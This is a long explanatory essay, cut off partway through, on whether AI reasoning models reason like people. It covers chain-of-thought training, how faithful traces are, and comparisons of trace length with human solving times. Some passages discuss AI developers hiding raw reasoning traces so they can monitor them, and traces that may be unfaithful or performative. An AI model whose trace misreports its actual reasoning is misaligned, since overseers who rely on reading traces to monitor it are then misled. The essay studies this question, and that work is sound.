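# Do AI reasoning models reason like people?

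## What is a reasoning model, and what would it mean for it to reason like a person?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working, sometimes pages of it, before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first to attract wide notice, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and published a detailed account of its training. Reasoning models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. Their working looks much like a person's, with plans, second thoughts and the occasional "wait". Researchers disagree about whether anything like human reasoning produces it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because "does it reason like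 us?" combines several questions, and people who answer different ones seem to contradict each other.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A chatbot writes everything this way. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these numbers by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human writing.

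A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. If it has to answer immediately, it runs its network only once to produce the first token of the answer. If it writes out its working first, it runs the network again for each token of the working, and each run takes in all the text before it. Later steps can then use an intermediate result such as "2 × 3 = 6", much as a person would use one written on scratch paper.

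The practice began in 2022 as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each problem they gave a model. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example explains that two cans of three make six, and that five and six make eleven, where a standard example would give only the answer, 11. The next problem concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after the standard example, but after the worked example it wrote out similar steps and reached the correct answer, 9. On a standard set of school word problems, the method more than doubled the largest models' accuracy without changing their parameters. Models below about 100 billion parameters gained nothing, because they wrote fluent but illogical working.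 In May 2022 another group introduced a simpler version, the instruction to "think step by step". Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* presents o1 as an extension of that trick.

Wei and colleagues called the written steps a "chain of thought" (here also called a "trace") because the steps mimic the way a person works towards an answer. They cautioned that this resemblance leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, though later enthusiasts tended to drop that caution.

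### How training made it a habit

Prompting works only when the user remembers to do it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, taught models to write out their reasoning by default. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives few details of how the company trained o1, but it does report results on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

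The fullest public account comes from DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, and trained it on questions whose answers a program could check. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, each with working followed by an answer. On a mathematics problem the program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An equally weighted reward went to attempts that put the working and the answer in their designated places. The training algorithm then graded each attempt against the rest of its group:

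advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts end in the right answer and all are properly laid out. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model changes in one step. Over the course of training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working also grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

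This reward does not depend on whether the working is correct. An attempt with two mistakes that cancel out receives the same reward as a flawless one. Guo and colleagues deliberately left the working unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. They also left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because a program cannot easily check whether a proof is right. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue against describing traces in human terms. They note that training of this kind pushes a model towards correct answers but does not guarantee that the trace is correct.

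Some developers do shape the trace during training, though for reasons other than making it truthful. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the version meant for the public, Guo and colleagues had people rewrite some traces in a natural, conversational style, had another language model rewrite more the same way, and trained on the results. They then added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy, and a safety reward that covered both the trace and the answer. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns. Guo and colleagues chose the first-person style because users like it, but they acknowledge that it may win "unwarranted trust", and they attribute R1's vivid style mainly to their own engineering.

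A human tone in a trace is weak evidence that a human-like process produced it. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) also warn in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a long study of R1's traces, that the human-looking patterns may owe a lot to the choice of training data and need not mean that the model rediscovered how people think. Even R1-Zero is not a clean test, because before any reinforcement learning its base model had already learned from a great deal of mathematics and code on the web, much of it with the steps written out.

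Most users never see a raw trace. OpenAI has hidden them since o1 and shows a model-written summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and keeping the trace free for monitoring. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold raw traces, according to Quanta Magazine. Even for the unit distance proof, OpenAI published a rewritten summary, which two human experts had prepared with help from another of its models. DeepSeek, by contrast, shows R1's traces in full. People who are struck by how human a model's thinking looks may therefore have read an edited version of it.

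### Result, process and report

A model could resemble a person in the answers it reaches (the result), in the computation that produces them (the process), or in the account it gives of that computation (the report). A resemblance in one of these does not bring the others along with it. An old puzzle makes this easy to see:

*A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?*

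If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then the ball costs five cents. Many people answer ten cents straight away, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Suppose three people get it right. Ada has met the puzzle before and remembers "five cents". Ben calls the price of the ball *x*, writes *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, and solves for *x*. Cleo tries ten cents, sees that the total is too high, tries five, and finds that it fits. Their teacher asks each of them to explain the answer, and all three hand in the same tidy lines:

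*Let the ball cost x. The bat costs x + 1.00. Together they cost 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, so x = 0.05.*

The three reports and their results are identical, but only Ben's report describes what happened. The teacher could not tell which one was Ben's by studying them.

She could find out by changing the puzzle. If the pair costs $1.30, the ball costs fifteen cents, but Ada may well still write five. If the pair costs $7.43 and the bat costs $2.19 more than the ball, Ben needs little more time than before, while Cleo has to make many guesses before she reaches $2.62. Differences in process show up in people's mistakes and effort, even when their answers and explanations hide them. Process therefore matters in practice, because someone who knows only that Ada got the first puzzle right will predict her next answer badly.

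A person can also reason well and get a wrong result. Ben might set up the right equation, and reason soundly until he makes a mistake in the subtraction. And "the same result as a person" is ambiguous on a puzzle that so many people get wrong. A model that never answers ten cents does better than most people, which makes it less like them.

In real traces, too, the quality of the working can differ from the correctness of the answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 cases in which Google's LaMDA model had reached the right answer, and found two in which the working was faulty and the answer was right by coincidence. Among 50 wrong answers, nearly half came with working that was almost right, apart from a minor mistake such as a calculator error or one missing step. Two in 50 is a small share, and these were school problems given to an early model, but the cases show that a marker who looks only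 at answers will sometimes reward bad working and fail good working.

A person's scratch work is part of their reasoning, and any explanation they give later is a separate text. A language model's trace has both roles. The model computes each later token from it, so it is part of the process, and readers also take it as a report of that process. It may work well in one role and badly in the other, because text that helps a model reach the right token need not describe how the model got there. Similarly, humming a tune might help a student remember a formula, though the tune doesn't describe the algebra.

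### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, offered a way to be more exact about "process". In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels of description. The top level describes what problem the system solves and why. The middle level describes the algorithm, meaning how the system represents its inputs and what steps it takes with them. The bottom level describes the physical machinery that carries out those steps. Marr used a cash register as an example. At the top level, it adds up prices. At the middle level, it may add decimal digits from right to left, carrying tens. At the bottom level, it may use cogs or transistors. Many algorithms can add, and many machines can run the same algorithm, so a description at one level leaves the others mostly undetermined.

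In the bat and ball example, the problem at the top level is to find half of the total minus the difference, given any total and difference. Ben and Cleo both solve that problem. Ada gave the same answer but does not solve it, because she has an answer for only one pair of numbers. Agreement at the top level requires right answers across the whole range of cases, which a single test score can't establish. All three people differ at the middle level but are alike at the bottom level, since they all use a brain.

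At the bottom level, a reasoning model plainly does not reason like a person. It runs on chips that multiply large tables of numbers, not on neurons, and neural networks are only loosely inspired by the brain. At the top level, a model can reason like a person, but this is a weak claim, since a pocket calculator adds like a person in the same sense. The live dispute is about the middle level, where the answer depends heavily on how finely the steps are described. A student and a model might both break a problem up, try something and check it, yet differ in every smaller step. Anyone who claims that they reason alike at this level therefore needs to specify how detailed the comparison is.

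The report is the system's own description of its middle level, not a separate level, and like any description it may be false.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. It doesn't have to list every multiplication, just as Ben doesn't have to mention his neurons. But it must include whatever decided the answer, and the steps it presents as producing the answer must be the ones that actually produced it. Ada's explanation meets neither requirement, because it leaves out her memory and includes algebra she never did.

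Two other virtues are easy to confuse with this one. A trace is plausible if it convinces a reader, and correct if its steps are valid and its conclusion true. The puzzle supplies a case of nearly every combination:

| What the solver did | What the solver wrote | Faithful? | Plausible? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the equation | The equation, ending in five cents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
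| Remembered the answer | The equation, ending in five cents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Took $1.00 from $1.10 | "1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10, so ten cents" | Yes | To many readers | No |
| Took $1.00 from $1.10 | The equation with a slip in it, ending in ten cents | No | At a glance | No |
| Solved the equation | The same steps in a private shorthand | Yes | No | Yes |

A reader can judge whether a trace is plausible by reading it, and whether it is correct by checking its steps. Judging whether it is faithful takes an experiment, like the teacher's change of numbers, because the trace has to be compared with the process that produced the answer, which the reader can't see.

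A plausible trace can also affect whether people accept a model's answer. Kambhampati and colleagues report a study in which people saw a model's answers to questions they could not check themselves. Those who also saw the trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 shows why the distinction matters. The company wrote that the hidden trace would allow it to "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". It concluded that it could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users, because monitoring works only if the trace is unaltered. DeepSeek, by contrast, applied language and safety rewards to R1's trace. OpenAI's choice removes one cause of unfaithful traces, but it does not make traces faithful, and rewarding right answers does not obviously do so either. A summary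 adds further doubt, since it can accurately describe an unfaithful trace.

### A warning about names

AI researchers tend to use terms that presuppose answers to these questions before anyone has investigated them. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist McDermott (1976) criticized researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who does this, he wrote, is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the part G0034 instead and seeing whether one could still convince anybody that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

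Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to the term machine "learning" and to the names of tests. A model that outscores people on a dataset with "reading comprehension" in its title may have exploited shortcuts, which are statistical regularities that give the right answer without the skill being tested. Journalists will still report that computers read better than people.

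Reasoning models have brought more terms borrowed from human thought. People speak of "thinking tokens", and DeepSeek's paper describes R1-Zero's "thinking time" as rising during training, although its researchers measured the length of the text. Their template for R1-Zero states that the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind", and the format reward went to working placed between tags that contain the word "think". The developers chose that word before training began, so its presence in the output is not evidence that the model thinks. The parallel with McDermott's programmers is not perfect. Renaming UNDERSTAND would not have changed how their programs ran, but a language model takes the word "think" as part of its input and might well write something different if "G0034" replaced it. Even so, a change in what the model writes would not show that the text describes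 a thought.

McDermott's point also implies, though critics of AI sometimes overlook it, that taking away a program's name cannot prove that the program doesn't understand. By his standard, "reasoning model" is itself a wishful mnemonic, and it is safest to use the term as the name of a training method.

### Who holds what

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model is "reasoning like a human would", and he is more interested in what such models can do than in objections to how they do it. Kanishk Gandhi, a graduate student at Stanford, told IEEE Spectrum that training has given models strategies that mirror human ones, such as splitting a problem into simpler parts and going back to correct a mistake. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University grants that the models work but denies that their traces record any reasoning. William Merrill of the Toyota Technological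 Institute at Chicago sees no guarantee that a trace means anything. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to produce faithful traces. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that operates through non-human mechanisms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She wants right answers to come from the right reasons. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google cares whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever people call it.

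## Do models work through problems the way people do?

In the bat-and-ball puzzle, awkward prices slow Cleo down far more than Ben, so a teacher could tell their methods apart by timing them. Psychologists have long used response times to study mental processes they cannot see. A language model has no comparable response time, because its speed depends on the hardware it runs on, but the length of its reasoning trace can serve as a substitute.

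### Seconds and tokens

A group led by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko at MIT tried this. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the time people took over a problem with the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering it. An early version covered four kinds of problem. The version that the journal PNAS published in November 2025 covered seven. Its data have since supported two follow-ups: Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, reused six of the tasks, and Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, concentrated on the seventh, a set of visual puzzles. These are the problems and the human data as the follow-ups describe them:

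| Kind of problem | What the solver has to do | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Add or subtract | 84 | 60 people across both formats |
| Arithmetic in words | The same, with the numbers spelled out | 84 | As above |
| Syllogisms | Work out what follows from general statements | 32 | 24 people |
| Consistency | Judge whether statements fit together | 20 | 84 people |
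| Relations | Infer one relation from others, as in "A is taller than B, B than C" | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuition | Judge cause and effect in a short scene | 144 | 58 people |
| Grid puzzles (ARC) | Infer how one coloured grid turns into another, then apply the rule to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

Within each kind of problem, R1 tended to write longer traces for the problems that took people longer, with a mean correlation of 0.57. Across kinds, the averages correlated at 0.97. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic required the least thinking from both people and models, and the grid puzzles required the most. Fedorenko found the similarity striking because the people who build these models "don't care if they do it like humans".

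Those numbers need some unpacking. Hu and Wang compute the match within a task as

*r* = correlation of log(tokens in the trace) with log(human response time)

where each problem contributes one pair of values. The logarithms turn differences into proportions, so that going from 2 seconds to 4 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The result is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Here are four invented sums, with invented times for a person and trace lengths for three invented models:

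| Sum | Person | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 5 | 2 seconds | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 400 tokens |
| 38 + 25 | 4 seconds | 200 tokens | 1,100 tokens | 100 tokens |
| 38 + 25 + 47 | 8 seconds | 400 tokens | 1,210 tokens | 800 tokens |
| 38 + 25 + 47 + 86 | 16 seconds | 800 tokens | 1,331 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Correlation with the person | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Models X and Z both write 1,500 tokens in total, but only X writes more where the person takes longer, and a high correlation does establish that. It doesn't measure how steeply effort rises. Model Y also scores a perfect 1, although the person needs eight times as long for the last sum as for the first and Y's trace grows by only a third. In general, *r* equals 1 whenever tokens = *a* × (time)^*b*, for any positive *a* and *b*. Nor does *r* depend on whether the answers are right or what the traces contain,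 so X would get the same score whether its 800 tokens were careful column addition or unrelated text.

A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32), so on many problems people take a long time and R1 writes little, or the reverse. The 0.97 correlation is less interesting because it rests on seven averages. People do sums much faster than grid puzzles, so a model that wrote more for puzzles than for sums would do well on this measure even if the length of its reasoning varied at random within each kind of problem.

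### Does the extra length do any work?

PNAS later published three critical letters and a reply to each. The most direct challenge came from Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They argued that if long traces reflect the effort that hard problems require, changing the length should change how well the model does. They tested this on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model that users can set to low, medium or high effort, and in one condition they removed the trace altogether. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. On a set of 12 sums, people took longer to add two-digit numbers than single digits, while the model wrote about as many tokens for both.

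Vankov and colleagues suspect that the model has only learned how long an answer should be. Its training data paired harder problems with longer worked solutions, so it writes more when a problem resembles the hard ones. They point to earlier cases where a correlation with human data did not hold when the task changed. For example, Centaur, a language model that its developers presented as a tool for building theories of cognition, could repeat 256 digits perfectly in a memory test, which no ordinary person could do.

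Flat accuracy is less damaging on tasks where the model already gets nearly everything right. Wang left arithmetic out of his analysis because every reasoning model was at ceiling, so extra tokens couldn't improve accuracy. People can also get every sum right and still take longer over some of them. The condition without a trace is a more serious problem, because if a model answers as well with no trace, the length of its usual trace can't measure work that the answer needed.

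In their reply, de Varda and colleagues maintained that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length follows the features that make arithmetic hard for people. Hu and Wang repeated the length analysis on gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. They compared addition with subtraction, sums that need carrying with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two digits with one. They ran each comparison in digits and in words, on both models and at three effort settings, for a total of 48 comparisons. The harder version produced the longer trace in 47 of them. Carrying slowed people down reliably when the sum was in digits, but not when it was in words. Only the larger model's traces showed the same pattern.

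This is good evidence against uniform padding. It is weaker evidence against learned length, since a written solution to a sum with carrying has an extra step, and a model that had learned from many such solutions would write more there too. Counting the directions of the differences also reveals little about their size. Model Y in the invented table would pass every one of these comparisons, so the 47 out of 48 result is compatible with Vankov's nearly equal counts for one-digit and two-digit sums.

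Results from distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's traces, are harder to explain on the learned-length account. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment by Hu and other colleagues in which the imitators still appeared to work at length, but their mean correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. If copying long demonstrations were enough to produce the match with human times, the imitators should have kept it. They may just have copied badly, but the difference suggests that reinforcement learning contributes something that imitation does not.

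The match between models and people also clearly fails in some cases. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, researchers at several US universities found that R1 wrote around 300 more tokens when it had to square a number than when it had to add numbers and then square the total. It was also less accurate on the compound task. A person working step by step would normally take longer on the compound task, because it requires adding as well as squaring.

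Hu and Wang also tested whether the match between tokens and times depends on the effort setting. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at low, medium and high effort, and the correlations within tasks, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, barely changed. But the setting also barely changed the length of the traces, especially on arithmetic, and Hu and Wang state in their methods that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting failed to alter trace length. Their statistical test of "no difference" was also inconclusive, with Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43, where a value below one third would have counted as moderate evidence of no difference. Weak control over trace length may also affect part of the experiment by Vankov and colleagues, who used the same setting on the same model, which makes their condition without a trace all the more important.

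Hu and Wang conclude that the model learns during training how much to write for each sort of problem, rather than working it out afresh each time. They present this as a defence of the match, and compare the model to a skilled person whose approach changes little when given more time. Vankov and colleagues also think that training fixed the lengths, but they present this as a criticism. The two groups differ over whether a learned habit of writing more on hard problems counts as effort, which depends on whether the extra tokens improve the answers. To settle this, Wang proposes giving the same model the same problem many times with randomly assigned token budgets and measuring how the chance of a right answer changes.

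### Unfaithful traces, birds and cars

Suppose that trace length does follow difficulty. Two of the letters deny that this would reveal much about reasoning.

Hu, apparently the same researcher as in the follow-up, suggested that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", meaning text that helps the model produce the next piece of text without representing the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to reflect that computation accurately for its length to measure how much processing a problem takes, and that what people say while solving a problem isn't a transparent record of their thinking either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the model probably does the real computation in an abstract, nonverbal form.

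The reply seems right. Cleo's teacher could learn something from how long Cleo's pencil kept moving, even if she couldn't read the handwriting. Similarly, a longer trace involves more computation, whatever the words are. But if the words don't matter, the match concerns only how much work a problem receives, and Ben and Cleo can spend equal time on a problem while doing quite different things.

Dujmović compared a bird with a car to object that two systems can show matching behaviour without working alike. In an example invented here for illustration, a bird and a car make the same ten journeys of different lengths. Both take longer on longer journeys, so the correlation between their times might be close to 1, even though one flaps its wings and the other burns petrol. Their times match because distance affects them both. Perhaps difficulty affects people and models in the same way, as a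 property of the problems that any solver has to deal with.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. As Hu and Wang describe the exchange, they defended it at the rational level, not the algorithmic level. In Marr's terms, they placed the likeness at the top level, the problem being solved, and conceded that it doesn't extend to the steps used to solve it. Dujmović's point therefore still applies to anyone who infers a shared process from the match, and the researchers he criticised largely accept it.

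Agreement between models and people on which problems take more effort is less automatic than the comparison with the bird and the car suggests, because difficulty depends on the solver, while distance is the same for every traveller. A pocket calculator, for example, takes no noticeable extra time over seven-digit numbers. On the grid puzzles, Wang found that five reasoning models tended to write longer traces for the puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate trace before answering, showed no such relation (−0.05). So writing a lot of text is not enough to produce even this modest agreement, and something in the reasoning models makes their effort slightly more like people's.

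### Giving up and carrying on

Two solvers can find the same problems hard but behave very differently when stuck. One may give up after a minute while the other writes ten pages and gets the answer wrong. A correlation across problems can't reveal this difference because it doesn't compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

Wang made that comparison using the data from the original project, with six reasoning models whose parameters are public. On the grid puzzles, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed attempts at the same puzzle, by 0.24 on a logarithmic scale (about 27% more time if the logarithms are natural). The models' failed attempts, however, had longer traces than their successful ones, by a similar amount.

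The human result may be partly explained by some people losing interest and entering a quick wrong answer. In records of what people did on screen, the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. So some people gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed. When Wang accounted for the number of edits, the extra time on successful attempts fell by about half.

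The other tasks are less tidy:

| Task | People's successful attempts | Models' successful attempts | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Longer | Shorter | The models failed most of the puzzles |
| Intuition | Slightly longer | Shorter | The human difference could be chance (*p* = 0.087) |
| Relations, people and models analysed separately | Longer | Longer | Each model made only 5 to 8 errors |
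| Relations, analysed together on shared problems | Longer | Shorter | The same few errors |

The data limit what we can conclude about an individual solver. Each model tried each problem only once, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and other models that failed it. The human records don't identify who made which attempt, so the longer successful attempts may come from more diligent people rather than from a decision to persist. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and Wang tested none of the leading closed ones. R1 failed 237 of the 298 grid puzzles that Wang could score, and a stronger model might well divide its effort differently.

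If the difference is real, Wang's explanation for it is attractive. A sensible solver should carry on only while the next step promises more than it costs:

expected improvement in the answer from one more step > cost of that step

Each step of a problem takes a person time and can be boring, so people stop when progress looks unlikely. A model has a similar pressure to stop only if its training creates one, and none of the rewards that DeepSeek's researchers describe for R1 directly penalize length. With little pressure to stop, a model would be expected to continue. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 also wrote longer outputs when it got relational problems wrong.

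On the grid puzzles, failed traces contained more hedges such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length. Readers often take "wait" as a sign that a model has caught a mistake, which may sometimes be true. On relational problems, failed traces repeated themselves more than successful ones.

### Coding the steps

A trace's length doesn't capture most of what makes it look human, such as planning, false starts and checking. To compare these, researchers have borrowed a method used to study people. In the 1980s the mathematics education researcher Alan Schoenfeld recorded students and mathematicians as they solved problems aloud. He divided the transcripts into episodes such as reading, analysing, planning, exploring, carrying out a plan and verifying. Many of his students read the problem, quickly picked an approach and pursued it until they ran out of time. Long, fruitless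 persistence is evidently a human habit too, at least among novices who are being recorded. A mathematician working on an unfamiliar problem devoted far more of the session to analysing it, and kept stopping to ask whether the current approach was worth continuing.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, sorted the steps of models' mathematical traces into types of episode based on Schoenfeld's. Reasoning models and ordinary language models had different patterns of episodes. Exploration was a critical branching point associated with whether the answer was correct, and methods that shorten traces tended to remove evaluation and leave the rest. The main comparisons are between kinds of model, so these findings don't show how closely models resemble people.

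*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, looked for 28 elements of reasoning in models' traces and in a small set of transcripts of people thinking aloud. The elements came from cognitive science and included breaking a problem into parts, working backwards from the goal and monitoring one's own progress. According to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, success on difficult, open-ended problems was associated with varied reasoning, such as organising the problem in a hierarchy, reasoning backwards and deliberately reframing it. These patterns were much more common in the human transcripts. On a logic problem about a checkerboard, one person gave a short argument from the colours of the squares. R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens on the same problem, listing coordinates one at a time, switching between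 hypotheses and repeatedly trying to verify them before it arrived at an abstraction.

Both solvers ended up with an abstraction, and a rough description ("tried something, checked it, found a better way to see the problem") might fit both, but their detailed steps have little in common.

Such coding can describe a text accurately and still be wrong about how it was produced. Anyone coding the identical homework of Ada, Ben and Cleo would mark all three as setting up an equation and carrying it out, although Ada and Cleo didn't do that. Similarly, a sentence coded as "verification" has the form of a check, but researchers can't tell from the coding whether an error at that point would have changed the answer. To find out, they need experiments that alter the trace.

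Schemes made for people also contain only human categories. A coder whose categories are planning, exploring and checking will put every step into one of them, even a kind of step that no person takes. It is also unsurprising that human categories fit models trained on so much human writing. In their study of R1, Marjanović and colleagues partly avoided relying on human categories by deriving the stages from the model's traces. They found that R1 typically defines the problem, works through to a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer repeatedly before settling on a final one. They call some of this "rumination" because R1 often returns to ideas it has already examined.

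Differences between human and model traces are easier to interpret than similarities, though the comparison is never quite fair. A person thinking aloud leaves out whatever goes by too quickly to say, so a short transcript doesn't prove that the person took few steps. A model's trace, however, is part of its process. When R1 lists coordinates for thousands of tokens, it produces and rereads that list, whatever else the network is doing. A person who solved the problem from the colours alone didn't need to write or say such a list.

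### A debate inside the trace

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, checked reasoning traces for four features of conversation: a question followed by an answer, a change of perspective, a disagreement, and an attempt to reconcile the two sides. These were much more common in traces from R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, than in those from ordinary models trained to follow instructions. The reasoning models' traces read as though several people with different personalities and expertise were arguing. Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought" and attribute part of the models' advantage in accuracy to it.

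Besides counting, the researchers trained base models by reinforcement learning and rewarded them for accuracy. Conversational behaviour increased even though they did not reward it. Models first trained on dialogue-like working also improved faster. When the researchers strengthened a feature inside a model that is associated with surprise in conversation, the model's accuracy on a number puzzle roughly doubled. These results are better evidence than a resemblance in wording because they suggest that the debate-like style, or something that comes with it, helps the model get answers right.

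People also argue with themselves, and they often reason better when someone disagrees with them. But a group of people contains separate minds with separate information, while a single network writes every side of the argument in a trace, with access to everything written so far. The base models had also been trained on an enormous number of human arguments before the experiment began. Reinforcement learning may have favoured debate because it is an effective way to search for an answer, or because it was the most effective one already available in human text. The experiments by Kim and colleagues support the claim that conversation helps, but they can't distinguish between these two explanations of its origin.

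## Do the models' mistakes show that they only match patterns?

When the teacher changed the prices in the bat-and-ball puzzle, Ada's wrong answer gave her away. Critics of reasoning models use the same method. They change a problem while keeping the rule for solving it the same, and see whether the model still gets it right. Spelled out, their argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who reasons applies a rule, and a rule works the same way whatever a problem is about and however large it is.
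2. Reasoning models start to fail when the content or size of a problem changes, even though the rule hasn't.
3. So reasoning models do not reason. They only match patterns, meaning that their answers depend on how closely a problem resembles something in their training data.

If both premises are true, the conclusion seems to follow. Premise 2 depends on experimental evidence, which has changed a good deal since 2025. Although Premise 1 sounds like a definition, it is also a claim about people, because nearly everyone agrees that people reason.

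### Larger puzzles

The best-known evidence for premise 2 comes from a team at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. One short rule works for any number of disks: move all but the largest out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

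moves for *n* disks = 2 × (moves for *n* − 1 disks) + 1 = 2^*n* − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, another puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Ordinary language models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored close to zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also started to write shorter traces, although they were still well below their length limit.

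Two other results support the pattern-matching account better than the collapse does. Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, and the models still failed at about the same sizes, even though following a procedure should be easier than discovering it. The failures also had little to do with the length of the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained few large River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web.

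### Room, slips and impossible puzzles

Critics replied that the test measured the wrong thing. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and a model that has to list them all may fail because it runs out of space for its answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test that instead asked several models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. But that program is a textbook exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard versions of it are probably in the training data, so the models could have reproduced it from memory.

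They also pointed out that the models made mistakes long before reaching their output limit. With eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40, and with ten, it usually came within the first 100 moves.

An early mistake rules out a lack of space, but not ordinary carelessness. Imagine a solver who knows the rule perfectly and gets each move right 99.8% of the time. The chance of a flawless solution is then 0.998 multiplied by itself once per move:

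| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13% |

So accuracy can fall steeply as the puzzle grows even if the solver's method and care stay the same. But the actual collapse was sharper than a constant rate of slips would produce. DeepSeek-R1 solved only 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. It still collapsed when it was made to always pick its most probable token, which removes the randomness in its output. A constant rate of slips explains part of the decline, but the models' moves also seem to have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

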